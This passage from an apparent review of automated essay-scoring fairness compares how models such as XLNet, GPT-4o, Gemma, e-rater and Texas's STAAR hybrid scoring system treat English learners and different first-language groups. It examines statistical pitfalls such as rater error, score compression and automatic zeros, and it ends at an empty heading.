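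Kwako and Ormerod also tested whether XLNet's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to a score, contain information about the writer's group. They kept the scoring network fixed and trained a simple linear model to predict group membership from those numbers. Agreement with the true group was weak in almost every case, with kappa below 0.4, but kappa reached 0.75 for English learner status on the topic of distance learning. English learners wrote about a quarter of the essays on that topic and only 3 to 7 percent on five others, so XLNet may have had more examples to learn from. XLNet's gap for English learners on distance learning was 0.28, among the larger ones, but Kwako and Ormerod could not tell whether the network used the group information when scoring.

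### Human raters as the standard

All these figures measure departures from human raters' scores, and the raters may be wrong. If some raters overlooked a learner's missing articles because the argument was good, although the rubric asks them to count such errors, a machine that applied the rubric literally would appear biased against learners. If the raters were too harsh on learners and the machine somewhat less harsh, the machine would appear to favour learners. Kwako and Ormerod therefore claim only that XLNet differs from the raters, and accept that XLNet may be fairer.

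Test developers can partly solve this problem when students answer many questions. They choose a set of questions they believe is fair, use it to match students of equal ability, and check whether one group does worse than expected on the question under study. PERSUADE has no such set of questions, and Kwako and Ormerod knew of no public essay collection that did.

*Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the raters for the ASAP 2.0 essay collection were trained to avoid bias. Several of these researchers helped build the collection. Asian students still received slightly higher average scores than Black students, a difference that also appears in national assessments. The cause may be unequal schooling, the raters, or both, and comparing a machine's scores with those raters' scores cannot show which.

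### GPT-4o and Asian American writers

Prompted language models can score everyone far too low or far too high. In a June 2024 draft described by The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 PERSUADE essays using the human raters' scoring guide but no scored examples. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8, while the human raters' scores averaged 3.7. GPT-4o's average scores for White, Black and Hispanic students were each about 0.9 points lower than the human raters'. For Asian American students, the difference was about 1.1 points (3.2 versus 4.3).

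Johnson and Zhang thought the extra penalty unfair and could not explain it. One possible explanation is the compression of scores toward the middle. GPT-4o awarded only three sixes, compared with 732 from human raters. Asian Americans were the strongest writers in the sample, with a mean human score 0.6 points above the overall mean. If GPT-4o's average score rose by only two-thirds of a point for each extra human point, compression alone would lower this group's mean by 0.2 points more than the overall mean.

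Compression should also have reduced the deduction for Black and Hispanic students, whose mean human scores in PERSUADE are about 0.3 points below White students'. But the reduction would be only about 0.1 points, which the rounded figures in The Hechinger Report could hide. Comparing Asian American and White writers with equally good essays would be a better test.

Burleigh and colleagues found no such penalty when they had GPT-4o score about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0. Its mean score for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the human mean. They had given GPT-4o a sample essay for each score, along with the percentage of essays that received it, which probably kept it from scoring harshly overall. Compression at the top of the scale could also have less effect, because only 0.61 percent of the ASAP 2.0 essays had earned a six, compared with 5.6 percent in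 the ETS sample.

GPT-4o still compressed the scores, giving no sixes and more threes and fours than the human raters did. Burleigh and colleagues warn that this can be unfair to strong writers from low-scoring groups even when group averages match.

Trained models do not share a bias against Asian students. XLNet scored them slightly higher than White students with the same human score. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports that a small version of DeBERTa over-scored every racial group by nearly the same amount. The researchers trained it on 10,875 PERSUADE essays and tested it on 2,000 more. The SMD was 0.15 for White and Black students, 0.16 for Asian students, 0.17 for Hispanic students and 0.18 for all other students. All five values exceed the common limit of 0.10, so the model would fail a check on each group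 separately, but the groups differ from one another by at most 0.03.

This distinction matters for the remedy Badola and colleagues tried. They added essays written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the style of every group except White students, and retrained the model four times with different sets. The SMDs fell to between −0.02 and 0.09. The SMD for White students fell as well, and the spread between the highest and lowest group was 0.03 to 0.07 after retraining, no smaller than before. The researchers describe the lower SMDs as reduced bias, but the added essays had mostly corrected a leniency toward all groups.

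### Results for English learners

*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared the current version of Project Essay Grade (PEG), an established scoring program, with three large language models on 541 essays from one American school district. The writers were in grades 3 and 4, younger than those in the public collections, and roughly 40 percent were English learners. PEG combines more than 800 measured features with neural networks. The language models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each prompted to reason step by step. Each essay's score was the sum of six trait scores and ranged from 6 to 30.

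The prompt made a large difference. When Huang and Wilson told the models to act as experienced raters of that age group and gave them five scored essays, QWK rose from 0.46 to 0.72 for GPT-4o, from 0.30 to 0.69 for Claude and from 0.43 to 0.60 for Gemini. PEG reached 0.76, and two human raters reached 0.91, though the human figure comes from only 57 essays.

| Scorer | QWK, English learners | QWK, other students | Difference in average error size, learners minus others (points) |
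|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 | +0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 | −0.21, not significant |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 | −0.35, not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 | −0.24, not significant |

Every scorer had a lower QWK for English learners, but only PEG made significantly larger errors on their essays. If the learners' scores are closer together, the same errors produce a lower QWK. GPT-4o's average squared error was almost identical for the two groups, so a narrower spread of scores probably explains most of its QWK difference.

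Huang and Wilson conclude that the language models were more balanced than PEG. GPT-4o agreed with the human raters about as well as PEG did on learners' essays but less well on other students' essays, so the balance did little for learners. Among essays with equal human scores, learner status explained 0.9 to 1.6 percent of the variation in the language models' errors and had no significant effect on PEG's. Huang and Wilson measured only the size of errors, so these results don't show whether learners' scores were too low or too high.

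*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a prompted model scores students differently when it can recognise their demographics. GPT-4o scored 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics and, in a separate session, guessed whether each writer was a native speaker of English, with the option of answering "uncertain". Its definite guesses were right 75 to 87 percent of the time. But on five of the six topics at least 93 percent of the writers were native speakers, so answering "native" for every essay on those topics would have been right more often.

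On some topics, GPT-4o made larger scoring errors for writers it had correctly identified as non-native. Recognising them may not have caused the errors, because an essay full of unusual phrasing is easier to identify as a learner's work and may also be harder to score. Two thirds of the 561 non-native writers wrote about distance learning, so the results for each of the other topics are based on 26 to 60 essays.

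The largest reported penalty is for ESL learners who write very well. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (Fan and Yun, 2026) puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and examines the 731 essays with a human score above 0.8. Compared with native speakers, the learners were under-scored by 0.10 by a DeBERTa model and by 0.20 by RoBERTa, an older network.

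Fan and Yun had combined ASAP 2.0 with ELLIPSE to get more learners' essays. All the native speakers' essays came from ASAP 2.0, while about two thirds of the learners' essays came from ELLIPSE, which has its own language proficiency scoring. The gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between the two collections. Fan and Yun reduced it to 0.06 by training DeBERTa to produce similar representations of learners' and native speakers' essays that had nearly equal scores. The learners' essays whose scores rose most had many subordinate clauses and long sentences, averaging 21.8 words against 16.2 for all learners. This is consistent with the idea that the original model had scored ambitious sentences as if they were faulty, but a better match between the two collections could also have raised these scores.

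| Audit | Model | Essays | Result for English learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwako and Ormerod | XLNet, trained | 10,356, PERSUADE | 0.10 SD lower at equal human scores, not significant |
| Huang and Wilson | PEG, trained | 541, grades 3 and 4 | Errors 0.69 points larger on a scale of 6 to 30, direction unknown |
| Huang and Wilson | Three prompted models | 541, grades 3 and 4 | No significant difference in average error size |
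| Burleigh and colleagues | GPT-4o, prompted | About 5,200, ASAP 2.0 | Mean close to the human mean |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o, prompted | 5,592, PERSUADE | Larger errors on some topics when it recognised learners |
| Fan and Yun | DeBERTa and RoBERTa, trained | 731 high-scoring, ASAP 2.0 and ELLIPSE | 0.10 and 0.20 lower on a scale of 0 to 1 |

The results suggest that trained models disadvantage learners, but the evidence is thin. Only XLNet, DeBERTa and RoBERTa clearly gave learners lower scores, and rater error or the mixing of collections could account for much of that difference. Prompted models show no consistent penalty. Burleigh and colleagues' result for GPT-4o offers limited reassurance, because they counted a difference as practically important only if it reached 0.5 standard deviations, five times the usual limit for a group's SMD. They found a gap of 0.34 standard deviations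 between learners and other students in GPT-4o's scores. They report that the human scores led to a similar conclusion, so this gap alone is not evidence of bias.

### Differences large enough to change a grade

If XLNet's gap of 0.10 standard deviations is a real penalty, it amounts to about 0.1 points on the six-point scale, or one English learner in ten scoring a point lower. If 30 percent of learners would otherwise score exactly the pass mark, and the penalty affects them at the same rate as other learners, 3 percent of all learners would fail because of it, or 300 in a state that tests 10,000. Ordinary disagreement between XLNet and human raters is a greater risk for any single student, since their scores differed on a third of all essays.

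GPT-4o deducted an additional 0.2 points from Asian American writers, which would lower the scores of one in five of these students by a point. Its deduction from all writers was more than four times as large. An exam body could correct most of that by raising all the scores, but the difference between groups would remain. Fan and Yun report gaps equivalent to about half a point on a six-point scale for DeBERTa and a full point for RoBERTa. If these gaps are real, many of the strongest learners would get the wrong grade. They would seldom fail an exam, but they could miss a distinction or a place in an advanced class.

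## Comparisons by first language on tests of English

School audits compare English learners with their classmates, but on a test such as TOEFL, everyone in the comparison writes English as a second language. Mistakes in English are a legitimate reason for a lower score on such a test, so fairness depends on whether the machine gives a Korean speaker and a German speaker the same score for equally good essays.

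### e-rater and writers from China

ETS compared its own scoring program, e-rater, with human raters on TOEFL and on the GRE, an admission test for graduate school (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012, *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*). On TOEFL, e-rater tended to give writers from China, Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than the raters did, according to The Hechinger Report. According to *A few more e-rater notes*, a post on the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, the difference was 0.25 standard deviations for China, two and a half times the usual limit for a group, and smaller for Korea. E-rater gave Arabic and Hindi speakers lower scores than the raters did. On one of the GRE essays, it scored writers from mainland China 0.60 standard deviations higher than the raters did, or more than half a point.

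Haswell, Donnelly and colleagues (2012) record in *An Annotated Bibliography of Writing Assessment* that the ETS researchers called such differences "generally not large" but too substantial to ignore. In a later chapter on the GRE under the original title, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) report almost identical human and machine averages for most groups. The notable exception was mainland China, whose writers e-rater over-scored. The researchers found this puzzling because e-rater did not over-score writers from Taiwan, who speak the same language. On the GRE, at least, first language cannot be the whole explanation, and how people in mainland China learned English or prepared for the test probably mattered too.

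ETS suggested that the cause might be coaching schools that have students memorise long passages. A human rater may notice that such a passage is slightly off topic and mark it down, while e-rater measures only its good grammar and clear structure. The test-preparation teacher who wrote the TOEFL Resources post estimates that a few memorised sentences in perfect English could make up 15 or 20 percent of an essay.

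A second explanation concerns the way e-rater combines its measurements. For certain groups, well-organised essays with flawed grammar tended to get higher scores from e-rater than from the raters. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), a study of GRE essays, found that the raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. Good organisation can make up for weak grammar in a weighted sum, but not with a rater who never gives more than a 3 when errors obscure the meaning. Both explanations can apply to one essay if a student surrounds memorised paragraphs with weaker sentences. According to TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, reviewers in the 2018 study found that memorised "shell text" was common in essays from China.

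Students can learn to write for e-rater. In Huang (2014), *Automated versus Human Scoring*, 26 English majors at a university in Taiwan used Criterion, an ETS practice program that runs on e-rater. They had to keep revising each essay until it scored 5 out of 6, and they submitted each one 7.6 times on average. The 103 resulting essays averaged 4.65 from e-rater and about 3.6 from each of two human raters. E-rater's scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with one rater's scores and 0.24 with the other's, though the raters agreed fairly well with each other. The course requirement explains much of the low correlation, since it pushed nearly every essay toward the same machine score. The study had no comparison group with another first language.

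The effect on students depended on how ETS used the machine score. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) explains that e-rater contributed to the final TOEFL essay score but served only as a check on the GRE. On TOEFL, ETS averaged one human score with e-rater's and called in another rater only if the two differed by at least 1.5 points. Averaging halves an excess of 0.25 standard deviations, and few of the affected essays would have gone to another rater. On the GRE, any disagreement after rounding led to a second human score, and e-rater's score never entered the average, so the larger error there did less harm to the results.

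### The TOEFL11 essays and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5

Newer studies use TOEFL11, a public corpus of 12,100 essays from TOEFL tests in 2006 and 2007. It has 1,100 essays for each of eleven first languages, written on eight topics. At least two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5, and ETS usually averaged their scores to the half point. But the corpus gives only a band for each essay: low (1.0 to 2.0), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4.0 to 5.0).

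Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), in *Enhancing GPT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 2,640 of these essays and tested it on 880 others, 220 each by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, by John Maurice Gayed, reports that the model was more lenient than the human raters for all four groups, and most lenient for German speakers (SMD of +0.29). It met ETS's reliability thresholds only for Spanish speakers.

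Rater error and compression distort many audits, but they are unlikely to explain the German result. Rater error largely cancels out in group means, and compression should have lowered the scores of German speakers, who are the strongest writers in the corpus. Their scores could still be too high if the model always gives the likeliest band. Such a model puts an essay in the high band whenever it has a 60 percent chance of belonging there, although four in ten such essays belong lower. A group with many such essays gets too many high scores, even if the model handles all languages alike.

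The test was also small. It included only four low-band essays by German speakers, and the model rated all of them medium. Because the training essays came from the same topics and four language groups as the test essays, the results may not carry over to other writers.

### Gemma's scores for eleven languages

Gayed ran a much larger test on the whole corpus. He fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google, on 480 other TOEFL essays. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. The training essays covered two topics that do not appear in TOEFL11. For each essay, the model received the TOEFL rubric, the topic and the text, and returned a score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Gayed then converted the scores to ETS's three bands.

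Gemma assigned the same band as the human raters to 77.8 percent of the essays, with a QWK of 0.702. It was off by two bands on only two essays, both by French speakers, which the raters placed in the low band and Gemma placed in the high band. Both texts break off mid-sentence in the corpus, so the raters may have scored different text from what Gemma received. Agreement varied little by topic, with QWK ranging from 0.677 to 0.730, and was no higher on the two topics closest to the training topics.

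Overall agreement also differed little by first language, from 75.6 percent for Italian speakers to 79.8 percent for Turkish speakers, so an audit of agreement alone would have missed the differences in scoring. Within each human band, Gemma gave higher scores to speakers of the four European languages (French, German, Italian and Spanish) than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium essays and 0.30 for high ones. The order of the eleven languages was also much the same in every band, with rank correlations from 0.88 to 0.96.

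The gap had opposite effects on accuracy at the two ends of the scale, so it did not show in overall agreement. Of the essays that raters placed in the high band, Gemma gave the same band to 85.6 percent of those by German speakers but only 51.6 percent of those by Japanese speakers. If a university required a high-band essay, nearly half of these Japanese speakers would miss the requirement, compared with one in seven of the German speakers. In the low band, where Gemma tends to score too high, its lower scores for East Asian writers made it more accurate. It agreed with the raters on 66.0 percent of low-band essays by East Asian writers and 48.3 percent of those by European writers.

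Gayed checked whether the mix of languages in the 480 training essays could explain the pattern. He calculated an offset for each language, the average distance of its essays from the mean Gemma score of their band, in standard deviations. Languages with more training essays did not have higher offsets (the correlation was −0.43 and not statistically significant). Korean and Spanish had almost the same number of training essays, 56 and 52, but offsets of −0.34 and +0.11. This rules out a simple effect of the number of training essays, but the raters of those essays may still have been harsher on some language groups, and a model can learn this harshness from their scores, as Zhang warned.

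### Whether the gap is bias

Gayed leaves open whether the offsets reflect bias or real differences in quality that the three wide bands hide. His data strongly suggest that quality plays a part. His table lists the languages by the share of their essays that human raters placed in the high band, and Gemma's offsets follow almost the same order.

| First language | Training essays | Share in high band | Gemma's offset (SD) | Difference between the two ranks |
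|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 26 | 61.2% | +0.55 | 0 |
| Hindi | 13 | 58.4% | +0.29 | 1 |
| French | 23 | 41.8% | +0.32 | 1 |
| Spanish | 52 | 41.6% | +0.11 | 0 |
| Turkish | 9 | 35.8% | −0.01 | 0.5 |
| Telugu | 7 | 31.5% | −0.10 | 1 |
| Italian | 5 | 28.5% | −0.01 | 1.5 |
| Chinese | 83 | 25.0% | −0.23 | 0 |
| Korean | 56 | 23.0% | −0.34 | 1.5 |
| Arabic | 30 | 18.1% | −0.24 | 1 |
| Japanese | 50 | 17.1% | −0.34 | 0.5 |

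The last column compares each language's rank by high-band share with its rank by offset, where languages with equal offsets share a rank. The squared rank differences add up to 9, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 9)/(11 × 120), or about 0.96. High-band share also fits the offsets better than region does. Hindi, a non-European language, has the third-highest offset, while Italian has the lowest offset of the four European languages, equal to that of Turkish.

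Wide bands would produce this pattern even if Gemma scored every essay correctly. An essay in the medium band may have earned 2.5 or 3.5. Since most German speakers write well, their medium essays probably lie nearer the top of the band than Japanese speakers' medium essays do. The same applies in the high band. If the scores in each language group follow a bell curve that matches its shares of low, medium and high essays, about 63 percent of the Japanese speakers' high-band essays scored 4.0, compared with 41 percent of the German speakers'. A machine that scores half a point too low moves a 4.0 essay to the medium band but leaves a 4.5 essay in the high band.

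Error in the human scores works in the same direction, because a high-band essay by a Japanese speaker is more likely than one by a German speaker to have reached that band through generous scoring.

The bell curves also give a rough idea of how large these effects are. The third column below shows the gap between European and East Asian writers that wide bands alone would produce. The fourth adds rater error, assuming the human scores have a reliability of 0.8 within each language group.

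| Human band | Gemma's gap (points) | Expected from wide bands | Expected from wide bands and rater error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

On these assumptions, the two effects account for about 40 percent of the gap in the low band, half in the medium band and nearly three quarters in the high band. Gemma's tendency to compress scores would make the expected gaps somewhat smaller, and less reliable human scores would make them larger. With a reliability of 0.7, the expected gap in the medium band rises to 0.19. Some bias against East Asian writers therefore seems likely, perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 points. But that estimate depends on the shape of the score distributions and the reliability of the raters, which can't be determined from the public corpus.

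The close match with high-band shares is also not evidence against bias. German is closely related to English, which may help German speakers write better essays and also lead them to use phrasing that a model overvalues. Bias and real quality would then rise together across languages, so the rank correlation would be high with or without bias.

GPT-3.5 also over-scored German speakers, which gives Gayed's finding some support. The two models come from different companies and learned from different essays, so the over-scoring is less likely to be a peculiarity of Gemma. But both studies compared machine scores with the same human bands, so any distortion from the bands would appear in both.

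### Data that could settle the question

ETS could solve the problem of wide bands by releasing the half-point scores behind them. Researchers could then compare German and Japanese speakers who both scored 3.5, and calculate each group's mean error in points. To correct for rater error, they would also need the two raters' separate scores or a new independent rating of a sample of essays. They could then use Johnson and McCaffrey's methods to find out whether Gemma's scores differ by first language among writers with the same true score.

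Neither step would reveal a prejudice that all the raters share. For that, researchers need a measure of ability that does not come from the essay. Lee, Breland and Muraki (2004), in *Comparability of TOEFL-CBT Writing Prompts for Different Native Language Groups*, used the sum of each test-taker's reading, listening and grammar scores on an earlier version of TOEFL. For each of 81 essay topics, they compared the essay scores of East Asian and European writers with equal totals. About a third of the topics showed a statistically significant difference between the groups, but none of the differences was large enough to matter.

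The same comparison would work for machine scores. If European and East Asian writers with equal reading and listening scores received similar scores from human raters but different ones from Gemma, bias would be the most natural explanation. ETS should have the necessary scores for the TOEFL11 writers, who took the whole test. People from one country may have had more practice in reading English than in writing it, so a gap in the machine scores would mean little without the human scores for comparison.

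A second essay is a poor substitute for such scores. The GRE writing section used to have two essays, and ETS's *GRE Compendium* noted that when researchers studied one, the other alone did not estimate ability reliably enough.

### Opposite errors from different models

e-rater gave Chinese and Korean writers higher scores than human raters did, while Gemma scored them low for their band. Hindi speakers fared worse with e-rater and better with Gemma. Only Arabic speakers came out low in both. Part of the reversal may be statistical, since compression favours low-scoring groups in the e-rater study's comparison of means, while rater error counts against them in Gayed's comparison within bands.

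Compression is unlikely to explain the e-rater result, though. In TOEFL11, Chinese speakers are only slightly below average, so compression would raise their mean by much less than 0.25 standard deviations. It would raise Japanese speakers' scores more, yet Japan is not among the places The Hechinger Report lists. Unlike e-rater, which added up a fixed set of features that memorised paragraphs could satisfy, Gemma processes the whole text and may respond to phrasing that no one chose as a feature.

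An exam body that switches from one kind of model to the other therefore can't rely on its old audit. If ETS had corrected e-rater by lowering all Korean speakers' scores, the same correction applied to Gemma would have increased their shortfall. Test providers do not always compare groups early. *Operational validation evidence for the LanguageCert automated writing scoring system Phase 1*, on a current English test, leaves that comparison to the third phase of validation. Overall agreement, the usual starting point, would not reveal offsets like Gemma's even if LanguageCert had reported it separately for each language.

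## Records from a statewide exam: Texas

Texas is the best-documented case of an automated scoring system that determines students' actual exam results. Research audits run models on essays already collected, so a wrong score harms no one. The state exam, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), has used machine scoring since December 2023. About a quarter of the state's students are emergent bilingual, the Texas term for English learners, according to The Texas Tribune.

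Texas adopted machine scoring after a redesign that gave the exam seven times as many questions with written answers, according to the San Antonio Report. The state estimated that scoring everything by hand would require four to five times as many raters, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, and delay results (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading*).

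### How Texas scores a response

The reading and language arts test has one essay and two short answers in each grade from 3 to 10. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how a program from the testing company Cambium Assessment scored them.

When people score an essay, two raters each award up to 3 points for ideas and 2 for conventions, and the student receives the sum, up to 10. The program imitates this with two models for each part of the score, one trained on the first rater's scores and the other on the second's. Suppose one conventions model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 0, 1 and 2, and the other gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The probability that the two scores add up to 2 is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.39. This is the most likely total, so the essay gets 2 of the 4 points for conventions. Short answers, worth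 1 or 2 points, also have two models, but both are trained on the final human score.

The whole process has six steps:

1. Before the exam, Cambium trains the models on field-test answers from earlier years.
2. During the exam, the program scores every response. Blank, very short, copied or mostly Spanish responses get zero, and no person reads them.
3. About one in ten of the remaining responses go to human raters at random. The raters do not see the machine's score.
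4. Responses with unfamiliar vocabulary or unusual scores go to expert raters. An essay's scores are unusual if, for example, its two models are more than one point apart.
5. Responses with low confidence also go to human raters. A separate model estimates how likely the machine's score is to match a person's, and the program flags the bottom tenth.
6. A few days after the exam closes, Cambium retrains the models on human scores from the random check and scores everything again. Any further responses that the new models flag go to human raters too.

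In spring 2024, human raters gave the final score to 28.2 percent of 9,690,388 responses.

| Reason for human scoring | Responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual response | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |

The low-confidence share exceeds a tenth because the original and retrained models each flagged its own set of responses. The machine scored the flagged answers less accurately, matching the human score on 72.5 percent of low-confidence short answers, compared with 87.1 percent in the random check. Agreement between two human raters also fell on these answers, but by only 6 points. Human scoring therefore removes many of the machine's worst errors before students get their results, so statistics about the machine alone overstate the errors in final scores.

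Retraining fits the models to the current year's students, but human scores arrive slowly. Cambium had only 2,515 responses for the grade 10 essay. It trains on 70 percent of such a set, which here is about 1,760 essays. If emergent bilingual students wrote the same share of these as of the whole random check, about 380 of the training essays were theirs. The Texas Education Agency says the retraining data came mostly from responses on which two raters had agreed, so it probably included few essays that were hard to score.

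### One study before adoption and one after

The Texas Education Agency tested the program on spring 2023 responses that people had already scored. It reviewed the results before hybrid scoring began that December, according to its *Hybrid Scoring Resources Available*. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts* (2024), a guide from a regional education service center, reports that the program matched human raters at least as often as the raters matched one another. The guide lists male, female, Black, Hispanic and White students as the groups in the study, but not English learners.

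Results for Hispanic students are a poor substitute for results for emergent bilingual students. In the 2024 random check, Hispanic students wrote about 474,000 responses and emergent bilingual students about 217,000. Even if every emergent bilingual student were Hispanic, they would have written less than half of the Hispanic group's responses. A penalty of 0.20 standard deviations for them alone would then average about 0.09 across all Hispanic students, just under the usual limit of 0.10.

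The 2024 study added emergent bilingual and low-income students. For each short-answer question, the agency required the following:

- Exact agreement between machine and human scores no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two raters.
- A QWK no more than 0.10 below that of two raters.
- An SMD between −0.15 and 0.15, a looser limit than the one test developers commonly use for groups.

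Essay scores had to meet the same SMD limit and reach a QWK of 0.70. The reported essay score combines two raters' scores, so the agency had no measure of agreement between raters to compare the QWK with.

### Results for emergent bilingual students

The table shows the machine's results in the random check, averaged over eight questions of each type. The table reverses the agency's signs, so a positive SMD means the machine gave higher scores on average than the raters.

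| Score | Exact agreement, emergent bilingual | Exact agreement, White | QWK, emergent bilingual | QWK, White | SMD, emergent bilingual | SMD, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, 1 point | 95.6% | 95.7% | 0.91 | 0.90 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Short answer, 2 points | 78.4% | 78.1% | 0.80 | 0.78 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Essay, conventions | 60.0% | 55.4% | 0.82 | 0.82 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Essay, ideas | 57.3% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.87 | +0.04 | +0.02 |

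On average, the machine did not score emergent bilingual students lower than the raters did. A penalty for learners' grammar should be easiest to see in the conventions score, but on all eight essays the difference between machine and rater scores was at least as favorable to emergent bilingual students as to White students. In grade 9, for example, the conventions SMD was −0.04 for emergent bilingual students and −0.13 for White students.

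The differences on individual questions are also mostly small. For emergent bilingual students, the machine's scores were lowest relative to human scores on conventions in a grade 3 essay, with an SMD of −0.08, or roughly 0.1 points out of 4. The SMD for White students on the same essay was −0.15. The machine's scores for emergent bilingual students were highest relative to human scores on a grade 3 short answer, with an SMD of +0.13.

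One question, a two-point short answer in grade 10, failed the agency's criteria for emergent bilingual students. Two raters agreed on 83.6 percent of these students' answers, and the machine matched the human score on 77.8 percent. The shortfall of 5.8 percentage points exceeded the limit of 5.25. The question also failed for boys, with a shortfall of 5.5 percentage points, but passed for all students together, with 4.6. The raters agreed unusually often on this question, so the machine was held to a high standard. Its 77.8 percent is close to its average for emergent bilingual students on two-point questions.

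The machine also scored this question slightly lower than the raters did, with an SMD of −0.06 for emergent bilingual students and −0.03 for White students. Human scoring probably removed most of this gap. On the low-confidence answers, the machine's mean was 1.17 and the raters' was 1.41, a difference large enough to account for the machine's entire shortfall across all students. The agency reports the failed criterion in the body of its study, but in the summary it says only that every question passed on the full sample and calls the scoring fair.

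If the machine pulls scores toward the middle, it raises the average of a low-scoring group and could hide a penalty against that group. The agency's figures suggest that this effect is weak in Texas. A rough calculation from the spread of the machine's scores, their agreement with human scores and the agreement between raters shows the machine's conventions score rising by about 0.98 points for each extra point of true score. For a group 0.6 standard deviations below average, that would raise the mean by only 0.01 standard deviations. The increase could be nearer 0.04 if expert rereading makes the final human scores more reliable than the calculation assumes.

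These results for English learners are better than most research audits have found and come from a far larger sample. But the agency compared only means and overall agreement, not students with equal scores, so opposite errors for strong and weak writers could cancel out. The sample was also not fully independent, because on average 28.8 percent of its short answers and 17.4 percent of its essays had been used to retrain or test the new models.

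The results also cover only one year and one subject. Texas normally releases STAAR questions after use, so each year's exam has new questions and new scoring models. As of July 2026, the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* listed hybrid scoring studies for spring 2023 and spring 2024 but none for later exams. It also listed none for science or social studies, where weak grammar should not lower a score.

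### Zeros without human review

The group results leave out every response that got an automatic zero. Six rules produce these zeros, and in spring 2024 they applied to about 10 percent of essays, or roughly 320,000.

| Rule for an automatic zero | Share of essays |
|---|---|
| Eight words or fewer | 4.7% |
| At least 80 percent copied from the passage, question or directions | 3.9% |
| A refusal, such as "I don't know" | 1.1% |
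| Blank | 0.2% |
| Longer than 30 characters and mostly in Spanish | 0.1% |
| Mostly the same text repeated | under 0.05% |

The share was nearly 16 percent in grade 3. It was below 2 percent among short answers, partly because the copying rule does not apply to them and the minimum length applies only to one-point questions.

Most of these zeros are probably right, since human raters have similar rules for responses that are too short, contain no original writing or use another language. But a rule can wrongly give a zero to an essay that quotes the passage at length and adds a short, sound argument. The random check would not catch this mistake because it evidently excluded the automatic zeros. It covered 9.0 percent of all essays, which is one in ten of those left after the zeros were removed.

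Responses that the program flags for unfamiliar vocabulary go to human scorers. Expert raters gave these responses a zero 97 to 100 percent of the time, and the agency is considering whether such responses still need a human reader. It published no comparison with expert scores for the six rules that already let responses skip human scoring.

The Texas Education Agency also did not report how often each rule affected emergent bilingual students. The rule on Spanish must affect them almost exclusively. Students can take the reading test in Spanish through grade 5, and the agency has people score every answer on that version. The share of essays given a zero for being in Spanish was highest in grade 6, the first grade without that version, at 0.2 percent. Students with limited English also have more reason than others to copy sentences from the passage or write only a few words.

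Even rare mistakes could lower a group's mean score, and the published SMDs would not reflect the change. If the rules wrongly gave zeros to one in fifty of all emergent bilingual students, and each of those students' essays deserved 4 points out of 10, the group's mean would fall by 0.08 points. The agency could check for such mistakes by reporting automatic zeros by student group and having people score a random sample of the affected essays.

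The Texas Education Agency had described the rules differently to schools. In a letter to districts, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), it wrote that very short, repetitive, copied and foreign-language responses all went to trained human scorers. The letter concerned the December exam, and the agency may have changed its procedure before spring. But the agency wrote in its later study that it had used data from spring 2023 to settle the rules, including which responses people would read.

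The letter responded to complaints about a jump in zeros on the first machine-scored exam. *STAAR Test Scores Are Low as We All Knew They Would Be*, from the teachers' union Texas AFT, reports that roughly 8 in 10 answers on the December English II exam got zero, compared with about a quarter when people scored the spring exam. The state said that many students who take the December exam are retaking it after falling short. Figures from the Defender Network partly support this explanation. In spring 2023, 19 percent of first-time test takers got zero on their essays, compared with half of those retaking the exam. Weaker students, a harder question or the new scoring could explain the remaining gap between half and 80 percent.

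There is no sign in the spring 2024 data that the models give too many zeros. In the random check, the models gave zero for ideas less often than the raters did on all eight essays. In grade 10, the models did so 21 percent of the time and the raters 23 percent. The check covered only essays that the models scored, so it cannot show whether automatic zeros contributed to the December jump. The agency offered each district a count of its blank, coded and other zero-scored December essays, so it could probably publish the same breakdown by student group.

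### Rescoring requests

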